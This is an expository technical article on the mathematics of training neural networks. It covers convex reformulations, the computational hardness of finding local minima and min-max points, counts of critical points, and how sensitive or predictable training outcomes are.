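When near-zero loss is easy to reach, the important question is which of the many solutions training finds. Suppose the training data are only f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The functions [x]₊ and [x]₊ − 2[x − 1]₊ both fit perfectly, but at x = 2 the first gives 2 and the second gives 0. Which one training finds depends on the path of gradient descent, which the hardness results don't address.

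### An exact convex version of training

Pilanci and Ergen found a way to compute the global minimum for some two-layer ReLU networks. They add *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. They then rewrite training as a convex problem, in which every local minimum is also a global one.

The rewriting uses two observations. On an input x where it is active, a neuron with no bias, incoming weights u and outgoing weight a contributes a(u·x) to the output, so only the sign of a and the vector v = |a|u matter. The weight-decay penalty is (β/2)(|u|² + a²), where β sets its strength. For a given v, this penalty is smallest when |u| = |a|, where it equals β|v|.

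If two neurons with vectors v₁ and v₂ are active on the same data points and their outgoing weights have the same sign, replacing them with one neuron whose vector is v₁ + v₂ gives the same output on the data. The penalty doesn't rise, because |v₁ + v₂| is at most |v₁| + |v₂|. An optimal network therefore needs at most two neurons, one that adds to the output and one that subtracts from it, for each *activation pattern* (the set of data points on which a neuron is active).

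The convex problem has two vectors for every possible pattern. It minimises half the squared error plus β times the total length of the vectors, subject to linear inequalities that keep each vector consistent with its pattern. Pilanci and Ergen prove that its minimum equals the lowest regularised loss of the network if the network has at least as many neurons as the convex solution has non-zero vectors. With n data points, n + 1 neurons are always enough.

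For example, let the data be x = 1 with target 2 and x = −1 with target 1, and let β = 0.1. A neuron can be active on one point or the other, so the problem splits into two parts:

½(p − 2)² + 0.1p and ½(q − 1)² + 0.1q,

where p and q are the outputs at the two points. The minima are at p = 1.9 and q = 0.9. The corresponding network has one neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of √1.9, and another with an incoming weight of −√0.9 and an outgoing weight of √0.9. A network with only one hidden neuron could fit only one of the points, so the convex solution would not apply to it.

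The method's cost depends on the number of patterns. If the data span r dimensions, this number is at most

2 · [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose r−1)].

For 1,000 data points, the limit is 2,000 patterns in two dimensions but about 5 × 10²¹ in ten. The method therefore takes polynomial time when the number of dimensions is fixed, but is impractical for most real data. This polynomial running time doesn't contradict the hardness result for two dimensions, because Froese and Hertrich's networks have no weight decay and may be too narrow for the convex version to apply.

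Using only a random sample of the patterns takes less computation. This gives the true minimum if the sample includes all the patterns that some optimal network uses, but nobody knows these in advance. In Pilanci and Ergen's experiments, sampling often gave better results than ordinary training. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) applies sampling to models that learn from people's preferences between outputs. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) notes that restricting the weights can also make the full list of patterns manageable. If each neuron uses only two of 100 inputs, 1,000 data points allow at most about 10 million patterns, compared with up to about 10¹³⁹ without that restriction.

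Other researchers have extended the approach. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) adapts it to a penalty that limits how steeply the network's output can change. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) rewrites the training of linear networks of any width as an equivalent convex problem. That problem belongs to a family of convex problems that are NP-hard in general, so being convex doesn't guarantee that it can be solved quickly.

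### The set of best networks

The convex version also describes all the optimal networks. Mishkin and Pilanci (2023), in *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks*, show that the solutions of the convex problem form a many-dimensional version of a polygon. Each pattern's vector points in the same direction in every solution that uses it, though its length can vary. All the optimal networks give the same outputs on the training data. The critical points of the original loss correspond to solutions of the convex problem with some patterns left out, which connects this work to the search for local minima.

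The shape of the set of optimal settings depends on the network's width. In the example with two data points, a network with two hidden neurons has exactly two optimal settings, which differ only in which neuron does which job. They are isolated, so any path between them must pass through a higher loss. With a third neuron, one can gradually move the first neuron's job to the third, the second neuron's job to the first, and then the job held by the third to the second. This swaps the two jobs without raising the loss. The optimal settings therefore form a single connected set with infinitely many members.

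In *Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality*, Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024) prove that this happens in general for two-layer ReLU networks with one output and weight decay. At the smallest width for which the convex version is exact, the network has finitely many optimal settings, all isolated. As the width grows, connected groups appear and the isolated settings disappear. With n + 1 or more hidden neurons, all the optimal settings are connected. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) uses the same method to study networks with one-dimensional inputs.

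A connected set of optimal networks can still contain networks that behave differently on new inputs. Kim and colleagues construct data sets that several functions fit perfectly, each with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. In such cases, one could not tell from the exact lowest loss which function training would produce.

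## Checking, finding and counting local minima

Gradient descent only follows the slope downhill, so it can stop far above the lowest loss. Usually the most one can hope for is a *local minimum*, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. Checking whether a given setting is a local minimum, finding one, and counting them all present different difficulties.

### Checking a smooth loss

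The gradient of a smooth loss is zero at every local minimum, so the first test is to check the gradient. The second test uses the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues measure how the loss curves in different directions. A point with zero gradient is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, and it isn't if any is negative. A computer can do both tests quickly, but they are inconclusive when some eigenvalues are zero and none are negative. For example, w³ and w⁴ both have zero slope and zero curvature at w = 0, but only w⁴ has a minimum there.

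Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 that this remaining case is hard when there are many weights. Take a symmetric matrix M and the function

f(x) = ∑ Mᵢⱼ xᵢ² xⱼ²,

where the sum runs over all i and j. Every term has degree four, so the gradient and the Hessian both vanish at 0. Halving x divides f by 16, so if f is negative anywhere, it is also negative arbitrarily close to 0. The point 0 is therefore a local minimum exactly when f is never negative. If we write yᵢ for xᵢ², the condition becomes ∑ Mᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ ≥ 0 for all y without negative entries. A matrix with this property is called *copositive*, and deciding whether a matrix is copositive is coNP-complete.

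*Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization* (2020) points out that Murty and Kabadi's proof relies on matrices with very large entries, but that the problem stays hard with small ones. Graphs provide such matrices. Let Mᵢⱼ be −1 if points i and j of a graph are joined, and k − 1 otherwise, including when i = j. If c points are all joined to one another, setting their weights to 1 and the rest to 0 gives

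f = c(k − 1) − c(c − 1) = c(k − c),

which is negative when c is greater than k. A 1965 theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus implies that f is never negative if no such group has more than k members. Checking whether 0 is a local minimum therefore settles whether the graph has a larger group, which is a classic NP-complete question.

With three points, all joined, and k = 2, the function is

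x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ − 2(x₁²x₂² + x₁²x₃² + x₂²x₃²).

When only x₁ and x₂ change, the function equals (x₁² − x₂²)², which is never negative, but when all three variables change by t, it equals −3t⁴. In a larger example, the function might fall only when a particular group of hundreds of weights changes together.

According to *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020), a polynomial-time method can check whether a given point is a local minimum of a degree-three polynomial. For degree four and above, even deciding whether a local minimum exists is NP-hard.

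A small random change to a polynomial's coefficients almost always removes the zero eigenvalues that create the hard case, but zero eigenvalues are harder to avoid in neural networks. Without weight decay, the ReLU rescaling described earlier leaves the loss unchanged, so the Hessian has zero eigenvalues at most critical points. The zero eigenvalues from rescaling are harmless, because the loss is exactly constant along the corresponding directions, but others may not be. Mehta, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The loss surface of deep linear networks*, cite measurements of trained networks in which a vast number of eigenvalues were zero.

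### Checking a loss with bends

The loss of a ReLU network has bends where the gradient doesn't exist, and two conditions are commonly used there in place of a zero gradient. *Clarke stationarity* requires some weighted average of the gradients in the surrounding regions to be zero. Both |w| and −|w| meet this condition at 0, although 0 is the highest point of −|w|. *Fréchet stationarity* is stricter and requires that no direction from the point has a negative slope. Ye (2026) notes in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* that for piecewise-linear functions, the Fréchet stationary points are exactly the local minima.

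*Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) proved that testing an approximate form of stationarity is coNP-hard for piecewise linear functions. A short reduction from SAT shows why the exact test is hard. Each variable of a formula gets a weight wᵢ, and there is one additional weight, t. The value of a clause is the smallest of t − wᵢ over its unnegated variables and t + wᵢ over its negated ones. The function f is the largest of the clause values and −t.

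If f is negative, then t is positive, and every clause contains a variable with wᵢ above t or a negated variable with −wᵢ above t. Making each variable true if its weight is positive, and false otherwise, then satisfies the formula. Conversely, given a satisfying assignment, setting t = 1 and giving true variables weight 2 and false variables weight −2 makes f = −1. Since f is zero at 0 and scales in proportion to the weights, 0 is a local minimum exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

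Small networks are easier to check. In 2019, Chulhee Yun, Suvrit Sra and Ali Jadbabaie gave a method for testing local optimality at the bends of two-layer ReLU networks. If M data points lie exactly on bends, they can divide the area around the tested point into up to 2ᴹ regions, but the method uses the regions' geometry to avoid searching each one. Tian and So also give a practical test for whether a point in a two-layer network's loss surface is near an approximately stationary one.

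For functions made of flat pieces, Ye shows that checking a local minimum takes about sᵈ steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, where s is the number of bits needed to write down the problem and d is the number of weights. With 1,000 bits and 20 weights, that is about 10⁶⁰ steps. Ye proves that the exponent must grow in proportion to d, assuming that the exponent for finding k mutually joined points in a graph must grow in proportion to k. The announced refutation of the exponential time hypothesis doesn't contradict this assumption. The lower bound also applies to the training losses of some small convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across different parts of an image.

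### Finding a point where descent stops

*On the complexity of finding a local minimizer of a quadratic function* (2020) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient general method can avoid the difficulty of checking a given point by finding a different local minimum that is easy to verify. This holds even for quadratic functions on a region bounded by linear inequalities.

On a bounded region, gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero or the boundary blocks every downhill move. Such a point need not be a local minimum. It may be a *saddle*, from which the function falls in some directions and rises in others. It is easy to check whether a point meets this stopping condition, and at least one such point always exists because a continuous function on a closed and bounded region has a lowest point. Neural network weights have no built-in limits, but weight decay in effect bounds them.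 If the penalty is (β/2)|w|² and the rest of the loss is never negative, descent can't reach weights with |w|² above 2/β times the starting loss.

Fearnley and colleagues prove that finding a point where gradient descent stops is complete for PPAD ∩ PLS. The problem is in PPAD because these points are fixed points of a continuous map, and in PLS because the steps lower the function's value. It is also a special case of continuous local search (CLS), so the theorem implies that CLS equals PPAD ∩ PLS.

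With one variable, finding a stopping point is easy. If the slope is negative at the left end of an interval and positive at the right end, it must be zero somewhere between, and the sign of the slope at the midpoint shows which half to keep. Fifty halvings shrink the interval by a factor of about 10¹⁵. If the slope is instead positive at the left end or negative at the right end, that end is a stopping point.

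Fearnley and colleagues show that hardness holds even for functions of two variables on a square. They place the numbered points of an End of the Line problem along the square's diagonal. Each arrow between points becomes a path, along which the function falls if the arrow leads to a higher-numbered point and rises if it leads to a lower-numbered one. Off the paths, the function falls towards the corner that contains the known starting point.

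This function has stopping points where the original paths end, as intended, but also where a falling path meets a rising one. Those extra points would be easy to find and useless as solutions, so the proof adds a maze at each meeting point. The maze encodes a PLS problem, and any stopping point there solves that problem. Given any End of the Line problem and any PLS problem, a fast way to find stopping points would solve at least one of them.

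A short calculation shows why moderate accuracy is easier than the exponentially small tolerance in the theorem. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that descent uses a step size of 1/L. A step from a point with gradient g then lowers the function by at least |g|²/(2L). If the function starts at most 1 above its lowest value, descent can take at most

2L/ε²

steps before it finds a gradient no larger than ε. For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 steps, however many variables there are. For ε = 10⁻¹⁵ the limit is 2 × 10³⁰, although writing down this tolerance takes only 15 decimal places. The calculation assumes a smooth function, so it doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks. The hard functions, for their part, come from arbitrary circuits, and the theorem doesn't show that a network's loss can take the same form.

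### Two networks trained against each other

Accepting moderate accuracy no longer avoids the hardness when two networks train against each other. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training adjusts one network's weights to lower a function f and the other's to raise it. A *local min–max point* is a pair of settings where neither network can improve by following its slope. There may be no height function to guide the search, as in the earlier game where two learners circle the origin forever.

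Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2021 that smooth functions on bounded regions always have approximate local min-max points, where neither player can gain much by slightly changing its own settings. Finding one is in PPAD, and it is PPAD-hard when a joint constraint limits which pairs of settings are allowed. The hardness holds even when the tolerance is only polynomially small, although gradient descent finds approximate local minima quickly at that tolerance.

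The hard examples have the form f(x, y) = F(x)·(x − y), where the first player chooses x to raise f and the second chooses y to lower it. F assigns a direction to each point, and finding a point where no movement along F is possible is PPAD-hard. The second player lowers f by moving in the direction F(x). The first player's slope is F(x) plus an error proportional to x − y, and the joint constraint keeps this error small by keeping x and y close together. Both players therefore move along F and can stop only at an approximate solution to the hard problem.

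*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that the problem is PPAD-hard when the players face different constraints, even if f is linear in each player's variables. Linear programming can solve this linear case if the players instead have separate, fixed regions bounded by linear inequalities. Two networks' weights are normally chosen independently, so the results left open whether training them was hard.

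Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, removed the joint constraint. Their construction represents the values in a circuit by the distance between x and y, with a large distance standing for 1 and a small one for 0. Every local min–max point then solves one of two hard problems. If the distances match the circuit's rules, they give a solution to a PPAD-hard problem about circuits. If x and y are close where they should be far apart, they solve the older problem about F.

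Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* that the problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic polynomials in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete when two teams of two players have opposite interests. Zero-sum games are easy to solve with two players, but this result shows that with two teams they are as hard as general games. It is still not known whether they remain this hard for a fixed error, such as 0.01.

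Having few variables doesn't make the problem easy either. Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) prove in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem is CLS-hard at exponentially small tolerances even with one variable per player. They also prove that any deterministic method that can only evaluate the function and its slopes needs a number of evaluations proportional to 1/√ε to reach tolerance ε. For ε = 10⁻¹², that is about a million evaluations, ignoring constants. A single learner with one variable can reach the same tolerance by halving the search interval about 40 times.

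The results show that the guarantee for a single network does not extend to pairs of networks in general, unless P = PPAD. They don't prove that any real pair of networks is hard to train, because these functions encode circuits.

### Copies and genuinely different minima

The number of minima depends on whether weight settings that compute the same function count as different. Swapping two hidden neurons, each with all its incoming and outgoing weights, leaves a network's output unchanged. If a network has 100 hidden neurons, no two of them alike, rearranging them gives 100! ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ settings that compute the same function. With an activation function such as tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of any hidden neuron also leaves the output unchanged, which raises the number of equivalent settings to about 10¹⁸⁸.

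Copies that differ only in the order of their hidden neurons don't make the network's behaviour harder to forecast. If the starting distribution treats all hidden neurons alike, as standard ones do, these copies are equally likely, and a forecaster can add their probabilities.

Other minima compute different functions. Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1996 that a single neuron with d inputs and n data points can have about (n/d)ᵈ of them. For example, let a neuron with one input compute tanh(wx), and let the data be x = 1 with target 0.9 and x = 100 with target 0. The squared error is

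(tanh w − 0.9)² + tanh²(100w).

The second term is close to 1 except in a narrow valley around w = 0. The loss therefore has one minimum near w = 0, where it is about 0.81, and another near w = 1.47, where it is about 1.

If we give the neuron 100 inputs and repeat this pair of data points for each input, setting the other 99 to zero, the total loss is a sum of 100 separate losses, one for each weight. With 200 data points, this loss has 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ local minima, only one of which is global.

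The outcome is still easy to predict. With very small steps, each weight moves to 1.47 if it starts above about 0.031, and to a value near 0 if it starts below. If the starting weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the probability of reaching the global minimum is about 10⁻²⁹. Yet almost every run ends with a loss between 87 and 94, while the lowest possible loss is 81. We can therefore infer little from the number of minima about how predictable the final loss is.

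This example uses specially chosen data, but bad minima also occur in more natural settings. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir (2018) studied two-layer ReLU networks that learn to imitate another network of the same size from normally distributed inputs. They gave a computer-assisted proof that local minima with higher loss than the global minimum exist for target networks with 6 to 20 neurons. In their experiments, training often reached such minima, and more often as the networks grew. Adding a few extra neurons to the learning network made this much rarer.

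A ReLU network can also get stuck when every hidden neuron is inactive on all the data. Small changes to the weights then usually don't affect any output, so the network is at a flat local minimum, however high its loss is.

### All the critical points of a linear network

In a *linear network*, each neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, so there are no bends or saturating neurons. The simplest has one weight a into a hidden neuron and one weight b out of it. If it is trained to output 1 for an input of 1, its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The gradient is zero only when ab = 1, which fits the data, or when a = b = 0, which is a saddle because raising both weights equally from there lowers the loss.

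Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a linear network with one hidden layer is global. Kenji Kawaguchi extended this result to any number of layers in 2016. The squared loss of a network with one hidden layer is a polynomial of degree four, and although checking whether a point is a local minimum is hard in general for such polynomials, it is easy for these networks. A point is a local minimum exactly when its loss equals the lowest possible value, which standard regression methods can compute.

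The Hessian can still fail to reveal a saddle. With two hidden layers of one neuron each, the loss becomes ½(abc − 1)², and the origin is a saddle where the Hessian is zero. Kawaguchi proved that saddles whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue appear in general once there is more than one hidden layer.

For some linear networks, the complete list of critical points is known. *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) considers a network that reproduces 16 inputs after passing them through four hidden neurons. Each critical point corresponds to a choice of at most four of the data's 16 principal directions, which gives

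(16 choose 0) + (16 choose 1) + … + (16 choose 4) = 2,517

choices. The four directions with the most variation give the only minimum, and the other 2,516 give saddles. Each of these is really a continuous family of settings that compute the same function.

Mehta and colleagues add weight decay with a separate, randomly chosen strength for each weight, which breaks the continuous families of critical points into isolated ones. They then find every critical point by solving the equations that set the gradient to zero.

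These are polynomial equations, so a method from algebraic geometry called *homotopy continuation* can find all their solutions. For a network with one hidden layer, it can start from the equations wᵢ³ = 1, one for each weight, whose complex solutions are all known. It gradually changes these equations into the network's equations and tracks how each solution moves. Each solution's path either ends at a solution of the network's equations or goes to infinity. The last step keeps only the solutions whose weights are all real numbers.

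For example, adding the penalty 0.05(a² + b²) to ½(ab − 1)² gives

(ab − 1)b + 0.1a = 0 and (ab − 1)a + 0.1b = 0.

The method starts with 3² = 9 solutions, but these equations have only five. Three are real: the saddle at the origin and two minima with a = b = ±√0.9. The other two are complex, with a = −b = ±√(−1.1).

Bharadwaj and Hoşten (2023) extended the counts to more networks in *Complex Critical Points of Deep Linear Neural Networks*. They used 100 random data sets for each network, while Mehta and colleagues used 1,000.

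| Inputs, hidden neurons, outputs | Data points | Weights | Starting solutions | Complex solutions | Most real solutions found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 | Bharadwaj and Hoşten |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 8 | 6,561 | 33 | 9 | Mehta and colleagues |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 8 | 6,561 | 225 | 29 | Mehta and colleagues |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 12 | 531,441 | 2,537 | 73 | Mehta and colleagues |
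| 4, 3, 2 | 2 | 18 | 387,420,489 | 1,265 | 61 | Bharadwaj and Hoşten |

The simple method would need 3²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁵⁴ paths for a network with ten inputs, 100 hidden neurons and ten outputs. Better starting equations need far fewer paths, but the number still grows quickly with network size.

Mehta and colleagues also found local minima that aren't global. The theorems of Baldi, Hornik and Kawaguchi rule these out only when there is no weight decay. In one network with 12 weights, the global minimum has a loss of 7.137 and another minimum has a loss of 7.168. Each comes in four copies, which differ only in the signs of the weights into and out of the two hidden neurons. The second loss is less than 0.5% higher than the first, so it hardly matters for forecasting the loss which minimum training reaches.

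### Average counts for random losses

When a network is too large for a complete list, one can replace its loss with a random function and calculate the average number of critical points. The *Kac–Rice formula* does this by adding up a contribution from every setting w:

∫ (density of the gradient at zero) × (average of |det H| when the gradient is zero) dw,

where H is the Hessian at w and det H is its determinant. The determinant is needed because a steeply changing gradient passes through zero quickly, which makes it less likely to be near zero at any given setting.

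As an example of the formula, let L(w) = a cos w + b sin w, where a and b are independent standard normal numbers and w runs from 0 to 2π. At each w, the slope has density 1/√(2π) at zero, and the second derivative has average absolute value √(2/π). Their product is 1/π, so the integral is 2, which is correct because every such wave has one maximum and one minimum.

Antonio Auffinger, Gérard Ben Arous and Jiří Černý applied the formula to *spherical spin glasses*, random polynomials that physicists use as models of disordered magnets. When every term is a product of three variables, a polynomial in N variables has on average about e^(0.347N) critical points but only about e^(0.0132N) local minima, ignoring smaller factors. For N = 1,000, that is about 10¹⁵⁰ critical points and 560,000 minima. Nearly all the minima have values close to the lowest value.

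Anna Choromanska and colleagues argued in 2014 that the losses of large ReLU networks resemble these polynomials, with each term containing one variable per layer of weights. If so, bad local minima should become very rare as networks grow, and training should end at a similar loss from almost any starting point. To derive this model, they treated the inputs along different paths through the network as independent, and assumed that whether a path is active doesn't depend on the weights or the data. In a real network, many paths share the same inputs, and the weights and inputs together determine which neurons are active. Mehta and colleagues call the assumptions unrealistic.

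A random model can greatly overestimate the number of critical points of a linear network's loss. Mehta and colleagues compare exact counts for linear networks with a formula for random polynomials of the same degree whose coefficients are independent. For a network with ten inputs, two hidden neurons, two outputs and one data point, the formula predicts an average of about 1.3 million real critical points. The network never had more than nine, because all the coefficients of its loss depend only on the penalty strengths and the 12 numbers in the data.

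## Predicting the path of gradient descent

We can't predict which minimum a particular training run will reach from the number of minima alone. We could find out by running the training from the same starting point with the same data, but for a large model this takes as much computation as the run we want to predict, and a useful forecast has to be quicker.

There is a general argument that no method can predict every training run faster than carrying it out. Gradient training of suitably built networks can simulate any efficient computation, so a shortcut for all training runs would also be a shortcut for all efficient computations. Computer scientists believe that no such shortcut exists.

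### Training as a computer

Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that *stochastic gradient descent*, which here updates the weights after each single example, can imitate any polynomial-time learning algorithm. If such an algorithm can learn to label new inputs from a set of labelled ones, then some network of polynomial size can be trained to nearly the same accuracy in polynomially many steps. The network's starting weights are quick to compute and don't depend on the function to be learned. Some of the weights act as memory for the imitated algorithm, and the result holds even with small errors in every update. Predicting what such a network will have learned therefore requires predicting the output of the algorithm it imitates, which could be any efficient learning algorithm.

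The proof requires each update to use a single example. If each update instead averages over all possible examples, with a tiny amount of random noise, training can't learn *parities*. A parity function picks out a hidden subset of n input bits and reports whether an odd number of them are 1. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average gradient hardly depends on which one is the target, and the noise hides the small difference that remains. Abbe and Sandon show that for large n, the network is barely better than guessing even after 2^(n/10) steps. A task that is hard to learn can still have an outcome that is easy to predict, which here is accuracy near 50%.

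*On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2018) shows how to choose training data so that gradient descent carries out a computation. Its simplest model is a linear classifier trained repeatedly on the same examples in the same order. With a step size of 1, an example with input x and label y changes the weights from w to w + yx if y(w·x) is below 1, and leaves them unchanged if it is above 1. Weights of 1 and −1 represent "true" and "false", respectively.

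Two examples are enough to swap the weights −1 and 1. The first has x = 4 and y = 1. It changes a weight of −1 to 3, because −1 × 4 = −4 is below 1, but leaves a weight of 1 unchanged, because 1 × 4 = 4 is above 1. The second has x = −2 and y = 1, and it lowers 3 to 1 and 1 to −1. Longer sequences of examples copy values and combine them, so one pass through the data can evaluate a logical circuit and use its output as the input to the next pass. Deciding whether the first weight ever becomes positive is therefore PSPACE-hard. The same holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

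This result concerns the path the weights take and implies little about where they end up. The classifier's loss is convex, and Chatziafratis and colleagues note that, with weight decay, the weights in their examples end up close to the single optimum for the data, however complicated their path. Fearnley and colleagues draw the same distinction between this result and their own theorem, which concerns the difficulty of finding any stopping point.

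### How much a shortcut could save

The belief that computations have no general shortcut is partly a theorem. Some problems that a computer can solve in n³ steps can't be solved in n² steps by any program. But the argument is weaker for gradient descent, because Abbe and Sandon guarantee only that training takes at most polynomially more steps than the algorithm it imitates. This leaves room for a shortcut. If imitating t steps took t² steps of training, a forecaster who recognised the algorithm could run it directly, which would be a million times faster for t = 1,000,000.

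An explicit shortcut exists when the loss is quadratic in the weights, as in linear regression. The update on each example then multiplies the weights (with an extra entry of 1) by a fixed matrix. Chatziafratis and colleagues point out that one can multiply the matrices for a whole pass together, then square the result repeatedly to find the weights many passes later. For 1,000 examples and a million passes, this replaces a billion updates with about 1,040 matrix multiplications. With 100 weights, it cuts the computation roughly a hundredfold.

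Using many processors at once is another way to finish early. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that guesses all T states of a process together, then repeatedly corrects the guess with a linear approximation. If small disturbances die out over time, the waiting time grows at worst in proportion to (log T)², which is about 400 for a million steps, ignoring constants. If disturbances grow exponentially, the corrections converge too slowly to be useful.

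The method reduces waiting time but not total work. Its standard form uses a matrix for each step, with as many rows and columns as the process has variables. For a network with a million weights, each matrix would have a trillion entries. Chatziafratis and colleagues show that if the step size shrinks on a common schedule, finding the exact result of a single pass is as hard to speed up with parallel processors, whatever the method, as any polynomial-time computation.

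### From built networks to ordinary ones

The argument is weakest when applied to the networks that people train. Abbe and Sandon choose the starting weights carefully, and Chatziafratis and colleagues choose both the data and their order. Practitioners draw the starting weights at random and usually shuffle the data. No theorem shows that a typical run on photographs or text performs an arbitrary computation. The argument therefore rules out a fast method that works for every possible training run, but one may still exist for ordinary runs.

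Neural networks can represent parities that gradient descent can't learn in polynomial time, yet they learn practical tasks well, so practical tasks must have some helpful structure. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hard tasks create bad local minima. It studies *tree tensor networks*, which extend linear networks by multiplying signals together where the branches of a tree meet. For every target these networks can represent, even parities, each local minimum with the smallest possible weights is global.

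The difficulty comes from saddles rather than bad minima. For a parity of n bits, the loss around the half-learned solution is so flat that moving a small distance δ lowers it by at most roughly δ^(n/2). With n = 40 and δ = 0.1, that is about 10⁻²⁰. A run near such a point would look as if it had settled when it hadn't. A forecaster therefore can't infer from the absence of bad minima that training will reach a good one in a useful amount of time.

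### Fractal boundaries

Experiments can show how precisely one would have to know the set-up of an ordinary training run to predict it. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 272 weights on random data, using a separate learning rate for each of its two layers. He varied the two rates over a grid of 4096 × 4096 points, kept the starting weights and data fixed, and recorded whether each run converged or diverged within 500 or 1,000 steps. He then zoomed in on the boundary between the two outcomes about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

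New detail kept appearing in the boundary across more than ten orders of magnitude in scale. This was true of all six set-ups, including a linear network, training in small batches and training on a single example. The boundary's estimated dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, compared with 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a filled area.

The boundary's dimension, D, determines how much extra precision helps. The boundary touches about (1/s)ᴰ squares of side s. Each square has area s², so together they cover an area proportional to s^(2−D). Within that area, someone who knows the learning rates only to within s can't predict the outcome. Making s a thousand times smaller shrinks the area a thousandfold for a smooth curve (D = 1), but only about 22-fold for D = 1.55 and by 13% for D = 1.98.

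*Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) repeated the experiment on a small decoder-only transformer, the type of language model behind modern chatbots. The model had 95,973 weights and learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare. One learning rate applied to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and the other to the rest of the network. A run counted as converged only if its final losses averaged less than 0.4 times the initial loss, varied little and were clearly below the early losses. The boundary's dimension was between 1.54 and 1.98 in the regions examined.

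At the top of that range, the images look much the same at every magnification, and the outcomes at neighbouring points seem unrelated. Some of this irregularity may come from the cut-off at 0.4, since two runs that end at 0.39 and 0.41 fall on opposite sides of it despite behaving almost identically. Torkamandi lacked the computing power to test larger models.

Fractal boundaries can arise without a neural network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) finds them when a cosine ripple added to a simple loss is strong enough to make the loss non-convex. These boundaries affect only part of the range of learning rates. Far inside the stable region, a small change in the learning rate doesn't turn success into failure. But Sohl-Dickstein observes that the best-performing settings are typically near the edge of instability, so practitioners have a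 reason to use settings close to it.

These fractal boundaries separate runs that train from runs that fail. They don't show that the borders between the basins of different minima are also fractal.

### One changed weight

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested whether successful training runs separate. They trained a ResNet-20, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At a chosen point in training, they copied the network and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then finished training both networks with the same examples in the same order and the same random image distortions, so any difference at the end came from the change in weights.

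To compare the final networks, they measured the loss along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. They called its greatest rise above the values expected from the two ends the *barrier*, and treated a barrier of zero as a sign that both networks were in the same low-loss region.

Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier. The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, changes had to be about 10% as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier. Wider and shallower networks, larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training more stable, but no tested combination removed the sensitivity at the start.

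The distance between the two sets of weights didn't grow exponentially, so this isn't the kind of chaos found in some games, and the formula for the forecast horizon doesn't carry over directly. The results suggest instead that a forecast made from the starting weights would require almost exact values, while one made after the first few per cent of training could tolerate much larger errors in the weights.

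Models already trained on one task are usually more stable when they learn another, though more of the earlier training doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, from versions saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 training steps. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most training had the largest barriers. They found a similar effect in OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems.

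### Different weights and different behaviour

A barrier between two networks doesn't prove that they behave differently. The two-neuron network used earlier to illustrate convex training has two optimal settings, which differ only in the order of the neurons and so compute the same function. Both give outputs of 1.9 and 0.9 for targets of 2 and 1. Halfway between the settings, both neurons have the same weights and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so half the squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.625.

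Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the neurons of one network to match the other, but this didn't lower the barriers. Their matching method can miss the best order, so the test isn't conclusive. They also compared the networks' internal activity on the same images, using a measure that ignores the order of neurons. Networks separated by higher barriers had less similar activity. Averaging the outputs of two networks also improved accuracy more when their activity differed more, which suggests that they made different mistakes. Vision transformers, another type of image classifier, didn't show this last pattern after fine-tuning.

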